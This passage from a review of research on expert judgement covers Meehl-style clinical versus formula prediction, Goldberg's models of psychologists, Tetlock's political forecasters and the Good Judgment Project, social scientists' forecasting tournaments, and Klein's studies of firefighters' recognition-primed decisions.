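Much more evidence was available by 2000, when Grove, Zald and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 136 studies of predictions about health and human behaviour. The formula was clearly better in 63 studies, the clinicians were clearly better in 8, and there was no clear difference in 65. (Grove and Meehl's 1996 summary counted one more study in favour of the formula.) A difference counted as clear if it was at least as large as that between 50 and 60 per cent correct. If the two methods were equally good, the clear wins should have divided about evenly. The clinicians had extra information in most of the studies, and the formula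 had extra information in none. Grove and Meehl looked for a speciality in which clinicians reliably did better, but the eight studies that favoured clinicians had nothing obvious in common.

Clinicians still matched the formula in nearly half of the studies, and a professional who predicts less accurately than a formula may be far more accurate than an untrained person. Grove and Meehl also found that neither years of education nor experience made much difference to how accurate clinicians were relative to the formula, which is more relevant to training.

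### Models of 29 psychologists

A formula can outperform a clinician who has more information, partly because people are inconsistent. Goldberg (1970) showed this in *Man Versus Model of Man* by making formulas that copied clinicians.

He used data that Meehl had collected on 861 psychiatric patients with a clear diagnosis of psychosis, in which people lose touch with reality, or neurosis, an older term for less severe conditions such as anxiety. All had taken the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long questionnaire. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists looked at each patient's scores on 11 scales and rated how likely the patient was to be psychotic.

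Goldberg took one psychologist's ratings and used linear regression to find the equation that best reproduced them:

rating = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₁x₁₁

Here x₁ to x₁₁ are a patient's scores, and the weights b₁ to b₁₁ show how much each score influenced that psychologist's ratings. Goldberg fitted a separate model for each of the other 28 psychologists. He fitted the models to the psychologists' ratings and not to the diagnoses, so any information the models contained about psychosis came from the psychologists. He then measured how well the psychologists' and the models' predictions correlated with the diagnoses.

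| Source of the prediction | Correlation with diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Best linear formula, fitted to the diagnoses | 0.46 |
| Three scales added and two subtracted | 0.44 |
| Most accurate model of a psychologist | 0.43 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists' ratings | 0.35 |
| Typical model of a psychologist | 0.31 |
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |

Twenty-five of the 29 models were more accurate than the psychologists they modelled. When Goldberg fitted the models to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, 72 per cent were still more accurate, so their advantage did not depend on being tested on the patients used to fit them.

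A regression model of a psychologist's judgments can be more accurate than the psychologist. Suppose the psychologist judges how disturbed patients are by adding their scores on two scales. Patient A scores 5 and 4, a total of 9, and patient B scores 4 and 3, a total of 7. But the psychologist is distracted while reading A's scores and rates A 7, then gloomy while reading B's and rates B 8, so B looks more disturbed than A. Such errors are unrelated to the patients' scores, so they roughly cancel out over hundreds of patients, and the regression recovers the rule of adding the two scores. The model applies that rule every time and ranks A above B.

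Suppose the totals have a standard deviation of 4 and the moods add random variation with a standard deviation of 3. The ratings then have a standard deviation of √(4² + 3²) = 5 and correlate 4/5 = 0.8 with the totals. If the totals correlate 0.40 with the diagnosis, the ratings correlate only 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.32 with it. Removing the variation due to mood restores the correlation to 0.40.

A real psychologist may also know something that a linear model misses, such as that two high scores together mean more than their sum. Goldberg used an equation that takes account of both effects:

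accuracy = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

Rₑ is the accuracy of the best linear formula, and G is how closely the psychologist's model agrees with that formula. Rₛ is how closely the psychologist's ratings follow the model, and C measures valid knowledge that neither linear equation captures. For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Rₑ 0.46, Rₛ 0.77 and C 0.08. The model's accuracy is G·Rₑ, which was 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. The psychologist lost 0.07 of this by departing from the model and regained about 0.05 through knowledge the model lacked.

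Kahneman and Klein think the only plausible explanation for Goldberg's result is that human judgement is noisy. Averaging all 29 psychologists' ratings cancels much of the noise and, consistent with this explanation, a model of the average was no better than the average itself. But a linear model also discards mistaken rules about combinations of scores, even those a psychologist applies consistently. Psychologists then believed that such combinations were important for recognizing psychosis, but later research did not confirm this. Some of the models' advantage may have come from dropping these rules.

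Inconsistency also explains only a small part of the psychologists' errors. Removing it raised the typical correlation from 0.28 to 0.31, but the best formula reached 0.46. Most of the gap arose because the psychologists gave the scales the wrong weights, which reflects a lack of knowledge rather than a lack of concentration.

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, found the same pattern in 259 tasks (249 in the version published in 2008) from five decades of research. On average, people's judgements correlated 0.55 with the outcomes, and models of those people's judgements correlated 0.64. Most of the tasks were laboratory exercises. The figure for the models may be too high because it comes from the equation above rather than from tests on new cases.

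*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies, leaving out any in which people received feedback, because professionals seldom get it. Models again did better than people on average, with no clear difference between experts and novices. In one of the exceptions, clinicians estimated people's IQ from their responses to Rorschach inkblots, and the clinicians' correlations with the true scores were 0.14 to 0.17 higher than those of their models. Students in the same study beat their models by 0.19, so clinical training is unlikely to be the reason.

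### How much education and experience add

Spengler, White and colleagues (2009), in *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*, combined 75 studies in which 4,607 clinicians judged matters such as diagnosis, prognosis and treatment. Clinicians with more education or experience were more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations. The average member of the more educated or experienced group would be more accurate than about 55 per cent of the other group, where 50 per cent would mean no difference.

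Spengler and colleagues describe this as an increase in accuracy of almost 13 per cent. If half of all judgements were correct, the more experienced clinicians would be right about 53 per cent of the time and the less experienced about 47 per cent, which is a relative increase of almost 13 per cent but a difference of only about six percentage points. The effect was similar, at 0.16, in studies from 1997 to 2010 with another 6,685 clinicians.

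These averages may underestimate what training does for a complete beginner, because many of the studies compared clinicians with other clinicians or with graduate students. In 1988 Lambert and Wertheimer compared people who had no clinical experience with people who had a great deal, and found a difference of 1.71 standard deviations. That is only one study, but it suggests that most learning may happen early on.

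Vollmer, Spada and colleagues (2013), in *Expertise in Clinical Psychology*, tested 60 psychology students, 20 trainee therapists and 20 behaviour therapists with more than ten years' experience. The trainees scored higher than both the students and the experienced therapists on knowledge and skill in diagnosing cases and planning treatment. The experienced therapists may have forgotten what they learned or studied a different curriculum years earlier. The tests may also have resembled the trainees' coursework more than the therapists' daily work.

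Experience seems to make people more consistent. After adjusting for differences between tasks, Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts followed their own rules more closely than novices did. But the experts' rules were no better, and their judgements were no more accurate overall.

Karelaia and Hogarth's results on feedback may help to explain why. People improved most when someone told them how the available facts were related to the outcome. Learning only the outcome after each judgement did not help. Therapists in ordinary practice often don't learn even the outcome, and their confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making*, which covers 36 studies and 1,485 clinicians, found only a small association between the two.

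Experience looks more beneficial in studies of how clinicians reason than in studies of how often they are right. *Clinical Reasoning*, a 2023 review, describes research in which expert therapists gave fuller and more complex explanations of their patients' problems than trainees or therapists who were experienced but not expert. Trainees tended to ignore contradictory information or make it fit their first hypothesis. However, the review calls the findings on experience mixed, and a fuller explanation isn't necessarily more accurate.

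### Clinicians' replies

The best-known reply is that clinicians should ignore the formula when they know a rare but decisive fact. For example, a formula might predict that a man will go to the cinema tonight when the clinician knows that he has just broken his leg. Meehl accepted this, but according to the encyclopedia article *Paul Meehl*, he argued that mental health professionals rarely have such clear facts.

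There is some evidence that clinicians too often think they have found a "broken leg", a special fact that justifies departing from the formula. In a study by Melton that Meehl reviewed, 14 counsellors predicted the grades of 543 students. When counsellors knew the formula's prediction, their own tended to be less accurate than the formula's, although the difference was only borderline significant. Using the formula helped the worst counsellors, who then predicted as well as the best.

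Clinicians also object that statistics about groups don't apply to a unique patient. Grove and Meehl reply with the example of a physician who recommends a risky operation but won't tell the patient how often it kills people, because "you are unique". Few patients would accept that. Grove and Meehl admit that it is hard to choose which group's statistics to use, because a patient belongs to many groups with different recovery rates. A clinician who relies on past patients has the same problem.

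Other clinicians say that nobody has made a formula for their patients, but simple formulas can work surprisingly well. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* presents evidence that formulas with equal weights, or weights chosen by intuition, predict numerical outcomes better than clinicians. Grove and Meehl's results are a little less encouraging, since simple sums did not do as well as formulas with carefully estimated weights.

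The outcome measures in these studies are open to criticism too. In Goldberg's study, the "right" answer was a diagnosis, which can be wrong. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* found that such measurement errors make people look less accurate than they are. But the errors also make the models look less accurate, and Kaufmann and Wittmann found that correcting for them increased the models' lead over people. The lead was also larger when the outcome was objective than when it was someone's opinion or a test score.

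A better criticism of the measures is that a correlation treats all errors of the same size alike. Karelaia and Hogarth acknowledge that this may be wrong outside the laboratory. For example, failing to notice that a patient is suicidal is much worse than watching another patient unnecessarily. A deliberately cautious clinician could have a lower correlation but make better decisions, although a formula could also be designed to be cautious.

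The clinicians' most persuasive reply is that the task was unfair, because Goldberg's psychologists never met the patients and adding up 11 scores is what a formula does best. Among Karelaia and Hogarth's more complex tasks, people did better when they had to find or assess the relevant facts themselves (a correlation of 0.62) than when researchers supplied them (0.46). The comparison is rough because the tasks differed, but part of a clinician's skill may be noticing relevant facts.

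Meehl described a study in which three skilled judges read notes of first interviews with clients. The judges' predictions of how much the clients would improve were worthless and did not agree with one another. But the researchers also put the same judges' ratings of more specific features of each case into a crude formula, and its predictions correlated 0.52 with the progress of 47 new clients.

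## Specialists forecasting politics, society and technology

Political commentators and economists make predictions for a living, but they rarely state them precisely enough for anyone to check. A commentator who says a government "may well" fall can claim to have been right whatever happens. Researchers who study such predictions therefore ask forecasters for a probability.

A single forecast is hard to judge because unlikely things sometimes happen. Researchers can judge forecasts over many questions using the Brier score, the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The table shows two invented forecasters answering three questions.

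| Event | Happened? | Cautious forecaster | Squared error | Bold forecaster | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A president loses an election | Yes | 70% | 0.09 | 100% | 0 |
| Two countries sign a treaty | No | 20% | 0.04 | 0% | 0 |
| A currency falls by a tenth | Yes | 40% | 0.36 | 10% | 0.81 |
| Brier score | | | 0.16 | | 0.27 |

Both forecasters leaned the right way on the first two questions and the wrong way on the third, about the currency. The bold one was nearly certain about the currency, and so did worse than someone who answered 50 per cent to every question and scored 0.25. Forecasters can expect their best, meaning lowest, score when they report what they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 70 per cent likely can expect a score of 0.21 for saying so and 0.30 for claiming to be certain it will happen.

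A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen as often as the forecasts imply, so that about 70 per cent of the events rated 70 per cent likely happen. Good calibration isn't enough to make forecasts useful. Suppose 30 of 100 possible events happen. Someone who says 30 per cent every time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21, but gives the same forecast for events that happen and events that don't. Another forecaster says 60 per cent for 40 of the events, of which 24 happen, and 10 per cent for the other 60, of which 6 happen. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, but gets a better score of 0.15 because the forecasts have better resolution, meaning they better separate events that will happen from events that won't.

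### Tetlock's political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent two decades collecting experts' forecasts for his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He recruited 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on political and economic trends, and had collected 82,361 forecasts from them by 2003 (Tschoegl and Armstrong 2007, *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*). They had about 12 years' experience on average (Collins, *Expert Political judgment*), and many had doctorates. Tetlock typically offered them three possible outcomes, such as a situation getting better, staying the same or getting worse. He asked about subjects inside and outside their own fields, so he could compare specialists with well-informed non-specialists.

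The specialists did barely better than the informed non-specialists, if at all. Both groups often did worse than they would have by giving each of the three outcomes an equal chance. The experts did beat undergraduates at Berkeley, so knowing something about politics was better than knowing very little. These results fit Armstrong's 1980 conclusion, based on about a dozen small studies, that expertise beyond a low threshold doesn't make forecasts more accurate.

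Simple rules outperformed the experts, just as they had outperformed clinicians. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the experts were less accurate than rules that assumed the recent past would continue, and less accurate than sophisticated statistical models by a much wider margin.

The economist Bryan Caplan argued on Econlib (2005) that the comparison with random guessing was unfair to the experts, though he admitted that these findings could easily look like a refutation of his own research. He said Tetlock had asked hard questions and left out easy ones that experts would have got right. Tetlock had also supplied a short list of sensible answers, which gave the random guesser the benefit of a good deal of knowledge. Caplan's argument is a good reply to anyone who concludes that experts know nothing about politics, but it does not explain why the specialists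 did so little better than non-specialists who answered the same questions.

Bueno de Mesquita (2010), a political scientist, found the result unsurprising. He argues that expertise means knowing an unusual number of facts about a subject, and that experts aren't taught a reliable way to turn those facts into predictions.

Experts' accuracy was more closely related to how they thought than to their speciality. Using terms borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Tetlock divided experts into hedgehogs, who explain most events with a favourite theory, and foxes, who combine ideas from many sources and are more comfortable with uncertainty. Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports that the best foxes' predictions accounted for 20 per cent of the variation in outcomes, compared with less than 7 per cent for the worst hedgehogs. Foxes predicted better inside their own fields than outside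 them, but hedgehogs predicted worse inside theirs, perhaps because they knew more facts that they could fit to their theory.

Foxes also changed their minds more when events surprised them. Tetlock used the odds each expert had set beforehand to calculate how far the expert's confidence should have moved. According to Collins, foxes moved about 59 per cent of that distance and hedgehogs 19 per cent. For example, if an expert's confidence in a theory should have fallen from 80 per cent to 40, a typical fox's would have fallen to about 56 and a typical hedgehog's to about 72.

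Foxes were better calibrated than hedgehogs and better at distinguishing what would happen from what wouldn't, so their higher scores didn't come only from avoiding extreme probabilities. But Tetlock could more easily talk them into assigning competing possibilities a total probability of more than 100 per cent. The foxes also did not beat the simple rules.

Tetlock compared people who already thought differently, so these results don't show that a hedgehog who learned to think like a fox would forecast better. He and his colleagues needed an experiment to test whether forecasters can learn.

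### An hour of training in probability

In 2011, IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, sponsored a forecasting tournament. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) describe such tournaments in *Forecasting Tournaments* as competitions on equal terms that reveal who makes the more accurate probability estimates. Five university groups competed to predict events such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. Tetlock's group, the Good Judgment Project, recruited volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree and ran randomized experiments on them during the tournament.

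*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the tournament's first two years, which included 199 questions. The researchers randomly assigned some forecasters to about 45 minutes of online training in probability. The training taught them to start from how often similar events had happened before (the base rate), to average estimates from polls, models and experts, and to watch for overconfidence and neglect of base rates. The researchers also randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams, where they could share news and criticize one another's reasons.

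At the end of the first year, the researchers put the most accurate 2 per cent, 60 people they called superforecasters, in teams of their own. The table shows average scores in the second year, by how far ahead of a question's closing date people made their forecasts. These scores use a version of the Brier score that is twice as large for yes-or-no questions, so answering 50 per cent to all of them would score 0.50.

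| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Probability training reduced the error score of people working alone by 8 or 9 per cent. Among people without that training, working in a team reduced it by 17 to 38 per cent, but the first year's teams had also been taught to work together, so some of that benefit may come from instruction. The probability training helped people in teams less consistently, perhaps because teammates already corrected some of the same mistakes.

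The training had a similar effect in later years. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports that it improved the scores of people working alone by 10 per cent in the first year, 12 in the second, 6 in the third and 7 in the fourth. These gains are about 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations of forecasters' scores. They are modest in practice. Improving a score of 0.40 by 10 per cent is like always giving the correct answer a probability of 58 per cent instead of 55.

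The benefit is still remarkable for less than an hour of training. It lasted through tournaments of eight to ten months, on questions written after the training. However, forecasters could reread the material, and the researchers offered a revised version each year, so the study doesn't show that the effect of one lesson lasts four years. The four-year analysis also covers only people who answered more than 30 questions in a year, who were keener than most, so it leaves out trained people who lost interest.

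Training may have worked partly by making people update their forecasts more often. In the first year, trained forecasters updated more, and people who updated more were more accurate. But Mellers and colleagues found that training still helped after they adjusted for the number and timing of forecasts.

In the third year the researchers added political science lessons on subjects such as the influence of international institutions. They later asked trained forecasters to tick the principles they had used for each forecast. Forecasts based on comparisons with similar past events were more accurate than others, but those based on the political lessons were not. This is weaker evidence than the experiment itself because forecasters chose which principles to use, but it suggests that they gained more from learning about base rates than about politics.

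Forecasters who start from a base rate can still score badly on a single question. In September 2011, forecasters were asked whether a lethal clash involving government forces would occur in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20 per cent, roughly the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as months passed without a clash. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. The trained teams had probably reasoned well but been unlucky, which is why researchers need many questions to compare forecasters.

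### What made the superforecasters better

The superforecasters' scores were far better than any that training produced, but the researchers had selected them for their accuracy. If they had been lucky in the first year, their scores should have regressed toward the mean in the second. Mellers et al. (2015), in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*, report that this did not happen to the elite teams in either of two consecutive years, so much of their accuracy must have come from skill or effort.

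It is hard to say how much of the superforecasters' advantage came from working together. The researchers did not leave a random half of the top performers in ordinary teams, so there is no comparison group. The superforecasters also worked much harder, making an average of 7.8 forecasts on each question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. Keeping a forecast up to date matters a great deal. When forecasters in general said they were 100 per cent certain, they were right only about 70 per cent of the time early in a question's life and about 90 per cent near the end.

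*The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), a study of 743 of the forecasters, found that those with more cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness made more accurate predictions. The result for political knowledge is consistent with Tetlock's earlier finding, because being well informed about politics in general can help a forecaster even if specializing in one country adds little.

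### Social scientists predicting social trends

Tetlock's experts mostly predicted events that depend on a few politicians' decisions. Social scientists might do better at predicting gradual changes in attitudes and well-being, which they study directly. The psychologist Igor Grossmann and a large group of colleagues tested this by holding two forecasting tournaments during the Covid pandemic. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) reports the results.

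In the first tournament, 86 teams of scientists received more than three years of monthly American data on 12 measures, including political polarization, life satisfaction and racial bias. Each team chose which measures to forecast and predicted their monthly values from May 2020 to April 2021. The organizers also gave the same data and task to 802 members of the American public. After six months, they supplied newer data and ran a second tournament, with 120 teams, for the remaining months.

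Overall, the scientists were no more accurate than the public. They did significantly better on four measures: life satisfaction, polarization and two measures of bias about women and careers. Only the life satisfaction result held up strongly in a second kind of statistical analysis.

The organizers also compared the scientists with three naive statistical models that used no social science. One predicted the historical average, another continued a straight-line trend, and the third, a random walk, started from the latest figure and added random changes like those in the past. The scientists clearly beat all three models on only one of 12 measures in the first tournament and on five in the second.

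Beating all three models is a demanding test, because nobody knows in advance which model will do best. The scientists beat the average of the three on three measures in the first tournament and seven in the second. In the second tournament, they did worse than the average on polarization, where a straight-line forecast would have had about half their error.

The pandemic makes these results harder to interpret. Many scientists had assumed that the latest figures before it would continue, but several measures moved sharply in its first months. Their forecasts for the first six months were worse than those for the next six, although predicting further ahead is usually harder. With newer data, teams that entered both tournaments predicted the same later months more accurately in the second. But their updated forecasts were no better than those of teams that had just joined, so they don't seem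 to have learned much from seeing how their first forecasts turned out.

The more accurate teams based their forecasts on past data. About half of the forecasts relied only on theory or intuition, and in the first tournament these were not significantly better than the public's. Forecasts that used data were better than the public's by 0.39 standard deviations. Teams also did better if they came from several disciplines, used simpler statistical models, had entered forecasting tournaments before or included someone who had published research on the subject. Confidence was unrelated to accuracy.

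Specialized knowledge helped a little. Having published on the subject accounted for 0.7 per cent of the variation in accuracy, and tournament experience for 1 per cent. Teams also chose their own methods and subjects, so more able teams may simply have been more likely to use data.

The Forecasting Collaborative considers several explanations for the poor results, including the lack of cash prizes and the difficulty of applying research on individuals to whole societies. One of the more convincing is that social scientists learn to explain past events but rarely study how to make predictions. This would fit Lehman and colleagues' finding that graduate students improved at the kinds of reasoning their subjects taught, since most social scientists would have had little training in forecasting.

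Subject knowledge seems to have been more useful for forecasting progress in artificial intelligence. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had expected too little, but had come closer than superforecasters or the public. In a survey from December 2024, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics until about 2054, but by October 2026 it had solved hundreds of important ones. Most of the questions in Todd's comparison concern one fast-moving trend, so they amount to a small sample. Anyone who expected rapid progress, whether from knowledge or enthusiasm, would look good on nearly all of them. Some specialists expected too much. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress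 in 2025 had reached only about 65 per cent of the pace in their own scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent.

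## Kahneman and Klein on when expert intuition can be trusted

Clinicians and political experts seldom predict better than simple rules. But they have to predict what people will do months or years ahead, and they often don't find out whether they were right. Gary Klein formed a much higher opinion of experts from studying firefighters, who can soon see whether a plan is working.

*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) describes interviews with 26 fire officers, who had an average of 23 years' experience. Each officer described a difficult incident from beginning to end. The interviewers then went back over it to find points where the officer could have acted differently. They found 156 of these decision points in 32 incidents, and classed 132 as taking less than a minute.

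In 127 of the 156 decisions (81 per cent), the commanders recognized a familiar kind of situation and did what such situations usually call for. In 11 others they had to invent a response. They compared options in just 18, eight of which came from a fire at an oil pumping station that burned for almost a week and was unlike anything they had dealt with before. According to Kahneman and Klein, the researchers had expected the commanders to save time by comparing only two options.

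One commander had to rescue a semi-conscious woman who had jumped from a highway overpass and was hanging face down on the supports of a road sign. He first thought of the standard rescue harness, but it fastens from the front, and he imagined how dangerous it would be to turn her over. A second kind of strap had the same drawback, and he couldn't think of a simple way to adapt it. Then he remembered the belts that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which can be buckled from behind, and he sent for one. This took less than a minute, and he never compared one option with another.

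The belt was too big, and the woman slipped through it and fell, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander realized only afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists.

### Recognizing a fire and imagining the response

Klein calls this process recognition-primed decision making. In *Decision Making in Action*, Klein (1993) says that an experienced person who recognizes a situation knows which goals are realistic, which cues matter, what to expect next and what people usually do. In the simplest case, a commander recognizes the situation and takes the usual action at once.

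If there is time, the commander first imagines the crew carrying out the action and looks for anything that could go wrong. At a car crash, for example, a commander noticed that the roof supports had been severed. The standard procedure was to pry the car open with a hydraulic tool, but he imagined pushing the roof aside and lifting the driver out instead. He went through the rescue in his mind a second time and then ordered it, and the crew got the driver out that way.

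A commander who foresees a problem with a plan changes it, or moves on to the next most typical action if the problem can't be fixed. The commander takes the first plan that seems good enough, which the psychologist and economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. This suits firefighting because a fire grows quickly while the commander looks for a better plan.

The commander also has to notice when the situation is not what it seemed. In one incident, a commander arrived at a four-storey apartment building and saw no smoke. He found a fire in the laundry chute, judged that it had only just started, and sent crews with hoses to the first and second floors to get above it. They reported that the fire had already passed them. Back at the front of the building, he saw smoke coming from under the roof and pictured the fire reaching the top floor and pushing smoke along the hall. He switched from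 fighting the fire to searching for residents and called for more crews. The front stairs, which had not mattered before, were now the main way out.

A violated expectation can be useful even when the commander can't explain it. Another officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed what looked like the source of the fire, but the water had little effect. The house was also getting very hot and strangely quiet. He didn't know why, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement. The officer credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues think he noticed that the heat, the quiet and the water's lack of effect didn't fit a typical house fire.

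Klein (2008) describes the model as a blend of intuition and analysis, in which experts find an option by pattern matching and then test it by deliberately imagining how it would play out. The model therefore doesn't imply that experts should act on every hunch.

### Chess masters and their first moves

The idea that experts recognize good options came from research on chess. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe how Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud while choosing a move. Masters quickly thought of a few very good moves, while novices considered more moves with less sense of direction.

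In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon briefly showed chess positions to players and asked them to recall where the pieces were. Masters did much better than novices when the position came from a real game, but no better when the pieces were placed randomly, so their advantage was not a better memory in general. Chase and Simon estimated that a master can recognize 50,000 to 100,000 patterns.

Klein and colleagues later tested chess players to see whether the first option that comes to mind is usually good. The first moves the players thought of were much better than chance would produce. This is stronger evidence than the fire interviews, because researchers can judge the quality of a chess move independently of what the player says about it.

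This research does not show that stopping at the first good move is best. A reader of LessWrong user Stuart_Armstrong's post about it pointed out that chess teachers tell learners to look for a better move whenever they see a good one. Comparing options may be worthwhile whenever there is time.

### Nurses who noticed infections early

In research published in 1993, Klein's colleagues Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter also studied nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit. Some could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first could not say how. By asking about particular babies, the researchers worked out which signs the nurses had noticed. Some of these signs had not appeared in the medical or nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed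 the findings, which the researchers turned into a course for new nurses.

This is a considerable achievement, because it made one group's intuition available to others. But interviews about babies whose infections a nurse noticed can't show how often nurses suspect an infection that isn't there. *How good is our diagnostic intuition?* tested intuition more directly, by comparing clinicians' predictions with the results of 135 blood cultures from critically ill children. About 15 per cent of the cultures were positive, and clinicians had correctly predicted 82 per cent of those. But skill also requires avoiding false alarms, since someone who predicted infection every time would catch every case.

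Thompson and Yang are less impressed by nurses' intuition. In *Nurses’ Decisions, Irreducible Uncertainty and Maximizing Nurses’ Contribution to Patient Safety*, they argue that it is prone to bias and that nurses' decisions look worse when researchers test them under conditions such as time pressure.

### How strong is Klein's evidence?

In later studies, people relied on recognition less often than the fire commanders in the first study had. The table shows figures Klein published in 1993.

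| Decision-makers | Decisions made by recognition |
|---|---|
| City fire commanders, first study | 80% |
| City fire commanders, second study: experts | 58% |
| City fire commanders, second study: novices | 46% |
| Commanders at forest fires | 51% |
| Design engineers | 60% |
| Tank platoon leaders in their first ten days of training | 42% |

The first study counted trivial decisions as well as difficult ones, which helps explain its higher figure. The researchers classed a decision as analytical if they saw any sign that the person had compared two options, so the later figures may understate the role of recognition. Even so, those figures are hard to reconcile with Klein's statement in 2008 that recognition generally accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of decisions. The difference between expert and novice commanders in the second study could easily be due to chance, because it is based on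 only 81 decisions.

Interviews are also an imperfect way to find out how people think. The officers were recalling events, sometimes years later, and people often can't explain their own decisions accurately. In the first study, the researchers did not formally check whether two people would classify the same decision the same way, though a later check found agreement of 87 to 94 per cent. Klein accepts that the commanders might have compared options unconsciously, but says anyone who believes this has to provide the evidence.

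A more important limitation is that the fire study examined how commanders decided, not whether they decided correctly. Klein gives an example of the same process ending in disaster. In 1973, an Israeli general had to decide what to do about a Libyan airliner that had strayed over Israeli-held territory. It seemed about to land, then turned and fled west. The general tried and failed to imagine an innocent reason for this, so he concluded that the flight was not legitimate. In fact the crew were lost, and more than 100 people died after Israeli fighters fired on the plane. Klein writes that even in hindsight it is hard to name a better strategy, but failing to imagine an innocent explanation is weak evidence that none exists.

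The studies also don't show that recognition makes people better at their jobs. Another reader of Stuart_Armstrong's post suggested that experience both improves people's decisions and makes recognition work well enough for them to rely on it. On that view, a novice who copied the experts' method would gain nothing. Klein would probably agree, since he recommends giving people practice at recognizing situations and imagining how a plan would unfold, rather than teaching them the method.

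### The best practitioner and the best formula

The two traditions disagree about experts partly because they judge experts by different standards. Researchers in naturalistic decision making compare professionals with the best people in their field. In firefighting, for example, someone counts as an expert if colleagues say that a fire would not have spread so far with that person in charge. The 14 expert nurses in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses Patient Assessment Skills* (Miletello, 1995) had at least five years' experience in neonatal intensive care and a nomination from their managers.

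Heuristics-and-biases researchers prefer a harder test, which compares professionals with a model that makes the best possible use of the available information. Suppose that novices predict correctly 55 per cent of the time, the best clinician in a hospital 65 per cent, and a formula 70 per cent. The clinician is an expert by the first standard but falls short by the second, even if both sides accept the figures.

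Colleagues' opinions are a reasonable standard for judging expertise where colleagues can see the results, as they can at a fire, but are much less reliable elsewhere. Larrick and Feiler point out that an astrologer can reason coherently and eloquently about the stars without predicting anything. They count someone as an expert only if that person can repeatedly perform better than others.

The traditions also studied different kinds of work, so their different conclusions about expertise are unsurprising. Shanteau (1992) observed in *Competence in experts* that decision researchers had mostly studied experts who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive psychologists had concentrated on subjects such as physics, where the things under study stay the same.

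### The two conditions

Kahneman had personal reasons for distrusting intuition. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how well each would do. Reports from the training school showed that his predictions were almost worthless, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He called this unjustified confidence the illusion of validity.

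Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about many things when they began to work together, but their 2009 paper is subtitled *A Failure to Disagree*. Both accept Simon's view that "intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A cue in the situation reminds the expert of something stored in memory, and the memory supplies the answer. A nurse notices that a baby is ill in much the same way as anyone notices that a friend looks tired.

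If this is right, two conditions must hold before anyone can develop skilled intuition. The first is an environment of high validity, in which cues are reliably linked to outcomes. A building that is about to collapse probably gives some sign, but public information is unlikely to reveal that a share will rise, because investors would already have acted on it and raised the price. High validity doesn't require certainty. Good poker players lose many hands, but their judgement of which bets are favourable still improves with practice.

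The second condition is an adequate opportunity to learn the cues, which requires long practice and quick, clear feedback. The amount of practice needed varies widely. A common estimate for chess masters is 10,000 hours, though Larrick and Feiler report that some players have become grandmasters in 3,000. A child needs far fewer than a thousand examples to tell dogs from cats. Repeating easy cases does little after a while, so people also need practice that challenges them.

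The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls an environment "wicked" if its feedback tends to teach people the wrong lessons. He gives the example of a doctor in the early twentieth century who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. The doctor checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected many of them himself, and their illness seemed to confirm his intuition.

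Kahneman and Klein's own example of baseball scouts suggests that the two conditions do not guarantee skill. Scouts watch a huge number of players, and statistics on past performance provide useful cues. Yet many scouts ignored important statistics and gave too much weight to whether a player looked like an athlete. Slow feedback might explain this, since a young player may take years to succeed or fail. But the second condition explains less than it seems to if researchers can always find something wrong with the feedback after experts do badly.

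### Professions on Shanteau's lists

Shanteau had already reviewed which professions develop real expertise. The table shows his lists, as Kahneman and Klein report them.

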